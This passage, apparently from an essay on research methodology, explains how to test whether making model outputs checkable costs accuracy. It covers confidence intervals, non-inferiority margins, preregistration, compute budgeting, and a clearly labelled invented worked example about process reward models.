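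Three runs are also too few to estimate σ well. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two ways of preparing a vision-language model for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. The averages were 69.58% and 67.47%, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. The 2.1-point lead is 3.3 standard errors, which would be convincing in a large sample. But with so few runs, and nearly all the variation in one group, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about four standard errors each way and includes zero. The better method led in all three runs, so the gain is likely but not established.

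### A gain, no large loss, or no detected difference

Three possible conclusions of a study are easy to confuse. Claiming a gain requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie above zero. Claiming "no loss beyond a stated margin" requires the whole interval to lie above minus that margin, which the researchers must choose before they see the data. "No detected difference" means only that the interval includes zero, as it nearly always will in a small enough study.

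| 95% interval for the gain, in points | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| +0.6 to +3.4 | A gain |
| −1.1 to +1.7 | No loss beyond 2 points, but no gain shown |
| −3.0 to +3.4 | No detected difference |
| −1.7 to −0.3 | A real loss, smaller than 2 points |

The result in the last row does occur, though it may look contradictory. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how models solve puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences for four models, all below 5 points and well inside its 10-point margin. That margin would be too wide for an alignment tax, since Leike thinks that even a 10% loss might drive customers away.

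Singh gives a formula for planning a study with a margin m, assuming that the methods are really equal:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

For d = 15% and m = 2 points, the formula gives about 2,300 problems. If the checkable method really loses 1 point, only 1 point of the margin remains and the number rises to 9,300. The formula is right for ruling out a loss, which is what matters for a tax. Singh applies it to two-sided equivalence, which also requires ruling out a gain of the same size, and the resulting sample size gives only about 60% power for that test.

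Few researchers state a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had named a margin in advance. Researchers who choose the margin afterwards can always find one that fits the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) honestly reports such margins as exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out larger effects, and does not claim equivalence.

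### Fixing the plan and repeating the study

Before running the final tests, the researchers should preregister the comparison by writing down the benchmarks, the grading program, the number of attempts, the margin and the rule for each conclusion, and depositing the document somewhere that records the date. The plan should include tasks on which they expect the checkable method to lose.

Machine learning researchers have tried pre-registration in several forms. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a 2020 NeurIPS workshop that reviewed experimental plans before any results existed, and a 2023 template by Hofman and colleagues that also fixes the baselines in advance. Its own attempt to enforce a plan with software failed because the program meant to find numerical claims in the manuscript found none. *The norm, not the labels* (2026) compares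 ways to train networks for stress analysis in engineering. The researchers registered four runs, declared in advance that either outcome was publishable, and then rechecked their claims on cases they had held back.

One objection to registration is that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can run it first and register it later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because researchers can more easily try many versions and report one. Both points are fair, so a dated plan is most convincing when the final test uses problems or models that did not exist when the plan was registered.

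*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) gives an example of following a plan and shows why repeating a study is not enough. The paper investigates an automated search for better prompts and settings for a small language model. The reported gain held up on a second set of questions, but an audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. The second test used the same software, so it could not have revealed the error.

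Xu and Chen then inserted known defects into such a pipeline. Rerunning the test through the same pipeline reproduced the false result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. Reading the inputs and comparing scores with trivial baselines worked better as checks. In one test, two prompts found by search raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34 points, but only to about the level of always giving the most common answer. An independent replication of a negative tax should therefore use separate code and new training runs, and include a trivial baseline. Xu and Chen also recorded their departures from the plan. When they found they had missed a registration step in their fourth study, they downgraded all its results to descriptive.

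### Cost, secrecy and a smaller version

Fair comparisons take a lot of compute. Scoring the AlgoPerf entries took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or nearly 400,000 GPU-hours. Kasimbeg and colleagues think three repetitions would have been enough instead of five, which would have cut the compute by 40%.

A large developer can limit the compute this comparison needs by testing models well below the size of its products. Suppose runs at three sizes use 0.01, 0.1 and 1 unit of compute. Each group gets 20 tuning trials at each of the two smaller sizes and 5 at the largest, followed by two more runs of the best setting at every size. That is 9.4 units per group and about 28 for all three. If the largest test run uses a thousandth of the compute planned for the product, the study adds about 3% to that compute. The drawback is that the developer must then extrapolate the result to a thousand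 times more compute.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a company may refuse to reveal its data, training compute or best baseline. It can still publish the ratios of compute between models, as Lightman and colleagues did for their small models, and the result for each test problem. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, which keeps the text secret but later proves that nobody changed it. An outside body would have to count the registered plans, because a company could register ten and reveal only the successful one. Outsiders also can't judge whether a secret baseline was the company's best. A confidential audit or a replication on open models would make the claim more believable, though the replication would only cover the models it used.

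Small teams can keep most of the protocol by narrowing the claim. Xin completed 81 training runs on a single older graphics processor, in stages with rules fixed in advance. The first stage checked that the reported gain appeared before the compute-intensive tuning began. For reward models, a team could store one set of solutions and have every reward model choose among them, to avoid retraining the solver. Three sizes of one open model, five tuning trials per group and three seeds at the smallest size would be a reasonable minimum.

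The number of problems is the last thing to cut. Someone who trains on PRM800K has only the 500 remaining MATH test problems and needs other benchmarks to reach 2,900. The human check can be smaller if the expected benefit is large. The sample-size formula gives about 270 problems for detecting a 10-point improvement in readers' judgments when those judgments differ in correctness on 35% of problems. At 45 seconds per solution, that is about ten hours of reading in total for three groups. A research team that can't run all three sizes should test one and claim nothing about the others.

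### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a model with 2 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on 80,000 human step labels. At test time, the PRM picks one of eight solutions. The team trains the baseline on final answers with default settings and takes a majority vote over eight solutions. On three benchmarks, the PRM method scores 63.0% and the baseline 58.0%, so the team reports an alignment tax of −5 points. A second team then applies the protocol.

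| Correction, added to those above it | Best alternative | Checkable method | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the announced result) | 58.0% | 63.0% | 5.0 points |
| The grading program reads every answer | 58.7% | 63.0% | 4.3 points |
| Both methods get 20 tuning trials | 60.3% | 63.3% | 3.0 points |
| Both use the same inference compute | 60.7% | 63.3% | 2.6 points |
| The control gets the money spent on labels | 61.6% | 63.3% | 1.7 points |
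| The test includes all five benchmarks | 55.2% | 56.5% | 1.3 points |
| The models have 32 billion parameters | 78.4% | 79.2% | 0.8 points |

The grading program had missed correct answers that the baseline wrote outside the required box. Tuning helped both methods, because the best learning rate for the checkable method was just outside the range its designers had tried. The process reward model is as large as the solver, so scoring eight solutions takes as much compute as generating them. For the same total compute, the baseline can vote over 16 solutions. From the fifth row on, the best alternative is the control, which spent the $40,000 cost of the step labels on worked solutions instead. The control beat the baseline at every size.

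The first team had also run two other mathematics benchmarks and left them out. Including them lowers the gain to 1.3 points. The gain is 1.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.8 at 32 billion, the size the claim is about. This decline with size could be chance, because each of the three gains has a standard error of about 0.6 points. In the error formula, the measured gap of −5.0 points is the sum of a tax of −0.8 and errors of −4.2, of which 0.7 points come from faulty scoring.

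That figure comes from 6,000 problems with 12% disagreement and three training runs per group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs:

√(0.12/6,000 + 2 × 0.005²/3) ≈ 0.006

The 95% interval for the gain at 32 billion parameters is therefore about −0.4 to +2.0 points, which includes zero, so the study doesn't establish a negative tax. The second team had registered a margin of 1.5 points, and the interval rules out a loss that large. On 300 problems, readers correctly judged 80% of the checkable method's solutions and 68% of the control's. They judged only one of the two solutions correctly on 36% of the problems, which gives the 12-point improvement an interval of about 5 to 19 points.

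The team can report that the method makes solutions easier to check and that any loss of accuracy is less than 1.5 points with the same compute. If the true gain is 0.8 points, a study would need about 30,000 problems and 12 training runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.
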